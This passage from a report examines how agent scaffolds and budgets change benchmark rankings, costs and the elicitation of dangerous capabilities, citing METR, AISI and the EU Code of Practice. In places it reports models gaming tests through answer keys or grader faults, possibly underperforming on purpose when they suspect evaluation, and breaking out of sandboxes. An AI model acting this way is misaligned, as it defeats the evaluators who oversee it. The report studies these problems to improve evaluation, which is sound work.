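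These figures are almost the same as the model reliabilities for those two benchmarks. The formulas give such similar results only when *n*<sub>H</sub> is 1, so the model column appears to describe rankings from a single scaffold. If so, the formula implies that, with unlimited tasks, moving from one scaffold to three would raise the reliability from 0.33 to 0.59 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.55 to 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. On Online-Mind2Web, the reliability would still be only 0.35.

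Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. If a regulator asks whether a model passes 80%, a scaffold that adds 10 points to every model can change the answer. When the exact score matters, the scaffold's average effect and the difficulty of the tasks count as error, as in the last column of the sorting table. Hardy and colleagues find that exact scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. They advise against using these benchmarks for absolute scores.

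### Ranking models across several benchmarks

Leaderboards often average several benchmarks to rank models on agent work in general. This adds another kind of error, because a model may rank higher on one benchmark than on another. For an average over six benchmarks, *AI Cartography* (2026) counts any variation that changes a model's rank between benchmarks as error.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that ranking models on general agent work with a fixed number of tasks from one benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. The additional set of 13 benchmarks shows a similar pattern. About 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 at an estimated cost of $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

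Their published variances also allow a comparison between adding benchmarks and adding scaffolds. The table shows the results of putting their average estimates into the pooled version of the formula, assuming unlimited tasks.

| | One scaffold | Three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Nine benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.88 |

For this broad claim, adding benchmarks helps more than adding scaffolds, and adding both helps most. The benefit of adding scaffolds is uncertain because the data are consistent with a model–scaffold interaction anywhere from negligible to almost as large as the differences between models.

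Hardy and colleagues checked their adjusted ranking against four outside benchmarks. Its average rank correlation with them (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the scores. If there are no ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 89% and 73% of model pairs, respectively. The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but three of them had only six or seven models in common with the main data, and no single comparison was statistically conclusive.

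### The same total from different tasks

A model can get the same total score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks, as Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench showed. For example, one scaffold may have a good file editor and no browser, while another has a good browser and no file editor. If the benchmark contains equal numbers of editing and browsing tasks, the gains and losses cancel in the total.

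Hardy and colleagues estimate that the scaffold–task interaction in the nine benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds. For a task that a system would otherwise solve half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better suited to the task raises the chance of success to 74%, and one equally ill-suited lowers it to 26%. The model–task interaction is slightly smaller, at 0.88, and they estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold–task interaction is larger. They find about even odds on whether models or scaffolds have the larger average effects.

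The interaction between scaffold and task doesn't change how models rank within one scaffold, because the scaffold makes the same tasks easier or harder for all of them. But it matters to a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark. Two systems with the same total score could perform very differently for a company that only needs browsing.

### Separate ability scores for models and scaffolds

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, assume that the interaction between model and scaffold is zero. They adapt item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In their version, the chance that model *m* in scaffold *s* solves task *j* is

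*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*m*</sub> + θ<sub>*s*</sub> − β<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

where θ<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's ability, θ<sub>*s*</sub> is the scaffold's and β<sub>*j*</sub> is the task's difficulty. Changing the scaffold shifts every model by the same amount in log-odds, so the order of the models can never change. In return, the method can predict results for a pairing that nobody has tested, provided that the model and the scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data.

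Ge and colleagues used public results from four coding benchmarks and tested such predictions on the two that include more than one scaffold, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The method scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.852 and 0.839. A version that was fitted to the same results it predicted, with a separate ability for each pairing, scored 0.949 and 0.935.

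The predictions can also reduce the amount of testing needed. For 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the ability predicted before any testing was as accurate as an estimate from about 10 randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer gave an advantage.

This success is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' result because predicting individual outcomes is a different task from ranking models. When Hardy and colleagues refitted their pooled model, task difficulty accounted for about 33% of all variation, differences between models for 3.3%, and the general model–scaffold interaction for 0.8%. Interactions specific to one benchmark accounted for a further 1.4%. Ignoring these interactions makes predictions of individual outcomes only slightly less accurate, but they are large enough relative to the differences between models to reverse the order of many closely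 ranked pairs.

Ge and colleagues' measure of accuracy also can't establish that model and scaffold abilities add, because it barely distinguishes between very different theories of how the two combine. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting missing results by adding the two abilities scored 0.939. Assuming that a system is only as good as its weaker part scored 0.937, as did assuming that it is as good as its stronger part.

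Another check compared each model's estimated ability with its ability in one fixed scaffold on Terminal-Bench, and the correlation was 0.974. However, both estimates used results from that scaffold. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may be high because the average model had run in only about three scaffolds.

Of the 72 scaffolds in their combined data, 46 appear only once, so for those the method can't separate a good scaffold from a good match with one model. A single ability score for a scaffold may also not carry over from one kind of work to another. Claude Code ranks 65th because Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, the only benchmark in the data that included Claude Code. On CORE-Bench, the same model did far better in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold.

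### Few scaffolds and missing combinations

Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, and many models had run in just one. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the data contain 13 models and 14 model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran in both. The estimated interactions for these benchmarks rest on very little direct evidence and depend heavily on the statistical assumptions.

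The τ-bench Airline data also include the few-shot scaffold with leaked test tasks. This benchmark has the largest projected gain from extra tasks, 0.10, which may partly reflect that faulty scaffold.

With so few scaffolds, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, which is anywhere from almost no agreement to moderate agreement. Gringras ran all six models in the same four conditions and still got an interval from 0.000 to 0.879 for the reliability of a combined safety score. Running the missing combinations would help, but a handful of models, scaffolds or benchmarks is too few to estimate precisely how much they vary in general.

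Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. In the invented example, cutting the variance between models from 1 to 0.25 lowers the reliability of 50 tasks in one scaffold from 0.63 to 0.30, with no change to the benchmark or scaffold. Hardy and colleagues warn that a group of closely matched frontier models will produce low reliability figures even on a good benchmark. Ge and colleagues' data range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an ordinary change of scaffold is unlikely to reverse a gap that wide.

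The choice of scaffolds is harder to settle because the formulas treat the tested scaffolds as a sample from a larger population that nobody has defined. Most benchmarks in the leaderboard pair a general-purpose scaffold with one or two built for the task. That contrast may produce larger interactions than a choice between working agents like the three that Dan and colleagues compared. Scaffolds that developers build for their own models could also produce large interactions, and Ge and colleagues caution that their additive method may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

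## How scaffold choice changes cost, and why a score needs a budget

Two scaffolds can give the same model similar scores at very different costs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

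The size of the gap depends on the model. With Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive of the three scaffolds cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

### Where the tokens go

A model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each step adds *g* more, the total input over *n* steps is

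*nP* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The last term grows with the square of the number of steps. With *P* = 7,000 and *g* = 700, a 50-step run uses 1.2 million input tokens, and a 100-step run uses 4.2 million.

Liu and Han's measurements for GLM-5.3-Flash show how these quantities differ between scaffolds. Total input below is the number of steps times the average input per step.

| Per attempt, first run | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
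|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in the first call | 17,134 | 1,382 | 7,579 |
| Tokens added per step | 937 | 648 | 681 |
| Steps | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Total input tokens | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Cost | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan |

Claude Code begins with long instructions and tool descriptions, and it appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. OpenCode's first call is more than five times as long as mini-SWE-agent's, but OpenCode was cheaper to run because the model took fewer steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and with this model the scaffold with the shortest prompt used the most tokens.

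Most of this input is repetition, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In the 100-step example, only 76,300 of the 4.2 million input tokens are new. GLM's vendor charges 28.7% of the full price for a cached token, and DeepSeek charges 3.3%. If every repeated token came from the cache, the input would cost as much as 1.25 million full-price tokens at GLM's rate and 0.21 million at DeepSeek's, so a token count alone is a poor guide to the bill. Caching generally works only while the start of the input stays the same. If a scaffold rewrites old messages to save tokens, the provider may charge full price for more of the next call.

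Claude Code's use of the cache also made each step take about twice as long on the two models that Liu and Han ran on their own servers.

Subagents can reduce repetition. Splitting the 100-step run into two conversations of 50 steps would cut the input from 4.2 million tokens to 2.4 million if neither agent had to redo the other's work. But each subagent needs its own instructions, so a scaffold that starts many of them for small jobs could use more tokens overall. Running subagents in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tokens they use.

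Some scaffolds make extra model calls to plan, check or store lessons, and a step limit may not count them. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold called Agent Workflow Memory, which makes extra calls to write reusable instructions from earlier tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash on tasks in a Reddit-style forum, the scaffold used 87,200 tokens per task under a 10-step limit. A plain agent with a 15-step limit used 71,700, and both solved 47.5% of the tasks.

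Stopping late is expensive because the last steps resend the longest conversation. In the 100-step example, the final ten steps use seven times as much input as the first ten. If a scaffold lets hopeless attempts continue, it makes many of these long calls without solving any more tasks.

### A 40-fold difference in tokens

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a much larger gap than Liu and Han found. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each system had one attempt of up to 15 minutes per task. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens a system used, including those on failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved.

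| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Each model's scores stayed within 8 points across the scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold between Goose and OpenCode. OpenCode averaged about two idle turns per task, where the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose. Idle turns make the user wait longer, but they are too few to explain a 40-fold gap, and the total number of turns differed by only about 20%.

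The Goose figures look too low. They average about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen and 560 with MiniMax, compared with about 26,000 for Qwen in OpenCode. Even 750 tokens seems too few to hold the instructions, the task and a growing conversation. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single field in its logs, but for the other scaffolds they added up prompt, completion and cached tokens. The true gap is smaller if Goose's field omits repeated context, or if the others' prompt counts already include cached tokens.

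Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, though they consider the ratio sound because Goose reports a total. OpenHands and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, differ in token use by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax. The 40-fold figure is best treated as an upper estimate until someone recounts the tokens at the provider's end. Even if it is right, cache discounts could make the difference in cost much smaller.

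### Price and accuracy on a public leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used results and dollar costs for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For each benchmark, they plotted the best accuracy available at each price with each scaffold. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for the benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a saving this large would be worth roughly two years of progress.

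Each curve combines results from several models, so the two points being compared may come from different models. A team that changed its scaffold but kept its model might save far less than the hundredfold figure suggests. On GAIA, the test of general assistants, the specialised scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but others more expensive, less accurate or both.

Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy at a given price:

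log-odds of accuracy = *a* · log(price) + benchmark effect + (model effect or scaffold effect)

In a regression with only price and benchmark, the two explained about half of the variation (adjusted *R*² = 0.519). Adding a separate effect for each scaffold to that regression improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the regression favors scaffolds. Most scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so a scaffold's effect can be fitted to that benchmark's results, whereas a model's effect has to fit every benchmark the model ran on. The price term may also absorb some of the model's effect. Kapoor and colleagues list Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10, so the price of a run is a strong clue to which model produced it.

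The measured scaffold effects also depend on the baseline, a single general-purpose scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python code. A weaker baseline would make the specialised scaffolds look better. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance. The researchers published the code and describe the work as a first pass. The results support the claim that a scaffold can change the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a large factor, but they don't establish that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

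### Accuracy at different budgets

A system usually solves more tasks when its budget is larger, so it has no single accuracy. Its accuracy-against-budget curve shows the share of tasks it solves at each budget limit. The table gives points on two such curves for an invented example, in which the same model runs in a simple scaffold and in one that has it plan first and check its work.

| Limit per task | Simple scaffold | Planning and checking |
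|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 30% | 5% |
| $0.50 | 42% | 30% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 54% | 64% |
| $4 | 55% | 70% |

The curves cross at $1. Below that limit, the planning scaffold spends much of its money before it starts on the task. Above it, the simple scaffold gains little from extra money, while the planning scaffold can still find and fix mistakes.

An evaluator who tests only at $0.50 would choose the simple scaffold, and one who tests only at $4 would choose the planning scaffold. Comparing the simple scaffold at $0.50 with the planning scaffold at $4 is even more misleading. The score rises by 28 points, but 13 of those come from the larger budget, since the simple scaffold would also improve from 42% to 55% at $4.

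Hajimiri and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons of web agents. They gave the plain agent 15 steps instead of 10, which brought its token use closer to that of three scaffolds with memory or skill modules. On 655 tasks, it then had the highest average score with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of the tasks using 73,600 tokens per task, while the best of the other scaffolds solved 41.0% using 107,300. The plain agent also removed duplicated text from web pages, so the extra steps may not account for all of its lead.

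On the forum tasks, they raised the plain agent's step limit further. It matched Agent Workflow Memory at 15 steps and beat it at higher limits, and it still used fewer tokens up to 25 steps. They didn't give Agent Workflow Memory more steps, so the comparison covers several step limits for the plain agent but only one for Agent Workflow Memory.

A scaffold can also raise a score by getting the model to do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares four scaffold variants on ARC-AGI-3 and finds that they rank in the same order by average score and average cost. The extra spending may have caused the higher scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also has more of the game to play, and so spends more. Extra spending can't explain every gain, since Astra scored higher and cost less in ARC Prize's adapter.

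Whether a budget is set in tokens or money also matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored between 82.7% and 82.9% on 445 coding tasks. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores, counting any attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. But the average cost of an attempt differed by only 3% between the scaffolds, so a spending limit might have left the scores much closer together.

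No agent in that comparison worked under the limit, and an agent that knew about it might have finished sooner. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that no cost-aware evaluation has randomly varied the budget or whether the agent is told about it. Existing tables of cost and accuracy therefore can't show how much a tighter limit would change an agent's behaviour.

### Finding the cheapest system for a given accuracy

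We can compare systems on cost by discarding any system that another one matches or beats on both price and accuracy, and beats on at least one. The remaining systems form a Pareto frontier. Liu and Han's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks are a small example.

| Scaffold | Cost per attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.31 yuan | 52% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.35 yuan | 46% |
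| OpenCode | 0.41 yuan | 60% |

Claude Code was cheaper and more accurate than mini-SWE-agent, so a buyer comparing cost and accuracy can rule out mini-SWE-agent. A buyer who needs a solve rate of at most 52% would choose Claude Code, and one who needs between 52% and 60% would choose OpenCode. OpenCode costs 0.10 yuan more per attempt than Claude Code and solves about 8 more tasks in every 100. Each additional solved task costs about 1.3 yuan, roughly twice Claude Code's average of 0.6 yuan per solved task.

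A frontier drawn from a few runs tends to favour systems that scored well by chance. The 8-point gap between Claude Code and OpenCode could be due to chance, and their scores on the 445 other tasks were almost identical.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed budget and an open one

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports fixed-budget results separately from those of less restricted attempts. The benchmark, released in September, contains 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the official test, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

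Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI says the official run cost roughly $20,000 and keeps Astra's benchmark score at 3%.

Epoch AI also changed the scaffold and tried most problems several times, so the increase from two to five doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget per attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the cost of each success, which allows a rough separation of these effects. Astra solved two of the conjectures in every attempt, always for less than $300. It solved the other three in only some attempts, at costs from $363 to $1,384. The table uses these success rates to estimate how many conjectures Astra would solve on average with one attempt at each.

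| Limit per attempt | Average number solved |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $700 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 |

By this estimate, more than quadrupling the limit from $300 adds about one solved conjecture, and the rest of the increase to five comes from repeated attempts. The table is approximate because the attempts had different setups and some failed attempts may have had smaller budgets.

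Even the official limit was hard to enforce. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a solution that had cost $405, but they couldn't correct what Astra's budget tool had shown during the run. The tool still showed about $140 remaining when Astra had really spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure. The roughly $20,000 quoted for the run also seems to be based on the intended limit, because 65 failed attempts at $545 or more would have cost at least $35,000.

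By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, labels official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions separately. Only official runs count towards a model's score.

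## Testing for the most a model can be made to do

GPT-6 Astra's official score of two solved Erdős conjectures is the right one for comparing models. But a safety evaluator who needs to know whether a model can do something at all would care more about the three other conjectures that Astra solved in Epoch AI's less restricted attempts.

Suppose a developer will add stricter safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The model completes 35% in the reference scaffold, so the developer releases it without the stricter safeguards. If an attacker has a scaffold in which the same model completes 60%, the model was already past the threshold at release, despite its lower test score.

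### Why a low score proves little

The highest score testers have elicited from a model is only a lower bound on what it can do. A score above a danger threshold is therefore enough to show that the model can cross it, but a model that scores below the threshold might still cross it with an untried scaffold or a larger budget.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI runs every model in a simple scaffold with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high for the method to work, and because a fixed setup makes models comparable over time. With the limit, GPT-5.5 had a 100%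 success rate on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Even a much larger token budget may not be enough to show the most a model can do. AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole company networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It found that performance would probably still improve with more tokens, especially for recent models.

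A better setup may also appear after release. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings after the official result had been published. The model can change too. After its first round of testing, AISI received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. In 3 of 10 attempts, this version completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

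A measured score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are real. An agent can score higher than its ability warrants by finding the answer key, by exploiting a fault in the grader, or by chance. An evaluator who searches hard for the best result has to guard against these errors as well as against a weak scaffold.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR mostly measures this with two general-purpose scaffolds of its own, and sceptics suspected that commercial coding products would do much better. In February 2026, METR tested that suspicion with two models.

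It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple act-and-observe loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several subagents propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

METR also measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the agent can start subagents to search code or plan. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised its product for its own models.

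METR made two small changes to the versions it ran. It told the agents how many tokens they had left, and it retried model requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which a product did far worse than METR's scaffold, and checked the transcripts from those tasks for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. To catch cheating, METR used a language model to screen all the transcripts and had a person review the ones it flagged.

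METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. A shared budget could be unfair to a product that needs more tokens to do its best work, so METR plotted each system's score against the tokens it used. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

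To compare the scaffolds, METR used a bootstrap, which resamples the test results at random many times and recalculates the time horizons from each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The result is good evidence against the suspicion that METR had badly underestimated these two models by ignoring commercial products. It also agrees with METR's earlier, smaller tests, which found no major improvement from Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 or Opus 4, or from Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, since noise could hide a modest difference. It also doesn't show that ReAct or Triframe gets the best possible performance from either model, because a scaffold that nobody has built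 could do much better than all four.

METR lists several caveats to the comparison. GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for coding agents, might do much better in Codex than plain GPT-5, although METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. METR also considers its adaptations of the two products rough and thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

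The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage because they are mostly used interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries, it used most of them through a script that didn't print the answers. A scaffold designed for unattended work might avoid some of these failures, so a popular product is a sensible option for elicitation but shouldn't be the only one tested.

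### When the best score is too high

An evaluator who follows this advice will try several scaffolds and keep the best result. If the published score comes from the same tasks used to choose the scaffold, it will tend to be too high.

Take four scaffolds that are equally good for a model, each with a true success rate of 60%. On 100 tasks, chance alone gives each measured score a standard error of

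√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

If four scaffolds would each score 60% on new tasks, one might score 56% on the test, two around 60% and one 65% by chance. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the four scores is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value, which is 5 points here. An evaluator who reports the highest score would therefore report about 65% instead of 60%.

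The scaffolds run on the same tasks, so their errors usually aren't independent. Shared error doesn't affect which scaffold wins, so if it makes up a fraction ρ of the error variance, the inflation from choosing the winner is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the average inflation in percentage points, again for equally good scaffolds at 60% on 100 tasks.

| Scaffolds tried | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared |
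|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

The bias is smaller when one scaffold is clearly better than the others, because luck then rarely determines which scaffold scores highest. It is larger when the test has few tasks, as is common in safety testing because realistic tasks are expensive to build. For example, AISI's estimates for the longest cyber tasks are based on only six tasks.

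Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another removes the upward bias from the choice. With 100 tasks, an evaluator could use 50 to pick the scaffold and the other 50 to measure it, although the standard error would rise from 4.9 to 6.9 points. The separation has to cover all the elicitation work. If an engineer rewrites a prompt after reading failures on the reporting tasks, those tasks can no longer give an independent score. Rerunning the winning scaffold on the original tasks removes only part of the bias, because it corrects for lucky runs but not for a lucky fit between the scaffold and those tasks.

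METR's comparison may have a mild form of this bias. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Each commercial product was therefore compared with whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed better for that model. If three scaffolds are equally good and their errors are independent, the third will beat the higher-scoring of the first two only a third of the time. This makes Codex's poor result slightly weaker evidence against it.

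Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task can inflate a score much more. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would have scored 100% on CORE-Bench this way. Such a score is meaningful only if the person using the model can make several attempts and recognise the one that worked.

Selection bias raises the score and a weak scaffold lowers it, but the two errors don't reliably cancel. An inflated score may lead a developer to add safeguards that a model doesn't need, while an underestimate may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. A safety evaluator can reasonably worry more about the underestimate and still use separate tasks, because an unbiased score with an explicit margin is easier to check than a score that chance has inflated by an unknown amount.

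### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission publishes it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

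The chapter regulates models, not the systems people build from them. But under its recitals, signatories should consider the software into which others may integrate a model and the computing resources available when it runs. In this report's terms, a developer has to assess *M* while accounting for likely values of *H* and *C*.

Appendix 3.2 turns this into a requirement for elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise two risks, that the evaluation fails to bring out the model's abilities and that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The appendix gives scaffolding, tools, computing time, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what an evaluator can adjust. It also sets two minimum standards:

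- The evaluators' elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could manage.
- The test must match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tool access where appropriate.

The expected use includes products the developer is planning or considering, as well as known products built on similar models if the developer can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that plans to sell its model inside an elaborate coding agent would struggle to meet this standard if it tested only in a bare reference scaffold. The standard on misuse is harder to check, because nobody has a full list of the people who might misuse a model or the scaffolds they have built.

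Appendix 3.4 also covers the time and resources needed for good elicitation. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software faults or refusals that artificially lower the score. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Developers must explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and supply at least five randomly chosen input and output samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could reveal a scaffold that fails constantly, but would probably miss a fault that affects one run in twenty.

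The Code also requires a developer to update its report after release if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include access to new tools, more computing power at run time, changes in how others integrate the model, and better evaluation methods. A new scaffold that greatly raised a model's score on a dangerous task would seem to require an update, even if an outsider had built it.

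### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirements of Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had disclosed. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and, in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "pass@5" results, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both practices raise the budget without changing the scaffold.

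Elicitation also has to account for refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets a low score whether or not it could have done the task. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the report published with the model, Anthropic therefore includes a test of online influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" version, a research version without the usual refusals. That version remained well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously, while the finished model refused. If Anthropic had tested only the finished model, it could not have told whether the low score reflected safety training or a lack of ability.

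A scaffold can still limit a model whose refusals have been removed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November card on problems that teams had in a trial. Anthropic describes these as "not necessarily attributable to model capability" and points to the product interface and the use of tools. The trial may therefore have measured the system's weaknesses as well as the model's, and a better interface could improve the result without any change to the model.

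The November models also raise the problem of deception that the Code mentions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test could hold back, and no choice of tools would reveal it, though suspicion alone doesn't show that a model did so. AISI, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before release. Outside teams are likely to build different scaffolds and make different mistakes, so they may find abilities that the developer's tests missed.

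### How large a margin to allow

Signatories to the EU Code must include an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must report its details to the AI Office.

Past scaffold changes offer a starting point, but percentage points don't carry over well from one test to another. A 13-point gain means something different at 5% than at 50%, and a model that scores 95% can't gain 13 points. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, carry over better. (Some researchers instead convert a gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it.) The table shows four scaffold effects from the studies above as multipliers on the odds, and how each would change the score of a model that gets 20% on a dangerous task.

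| Model and change of scaffold | Observed scores | A model at 20% would reach |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, "minimal" to "full" | 52.5% to 65.5% | 30% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent to Claude Code, corrected CORE-Bench | 82.1% to 89.7% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent to Claude Code, original CORE-Bench | 42% to 78% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 at medium effort, CORE-Agent to Codex CLI | 51.3% to 94.9% | 81% |

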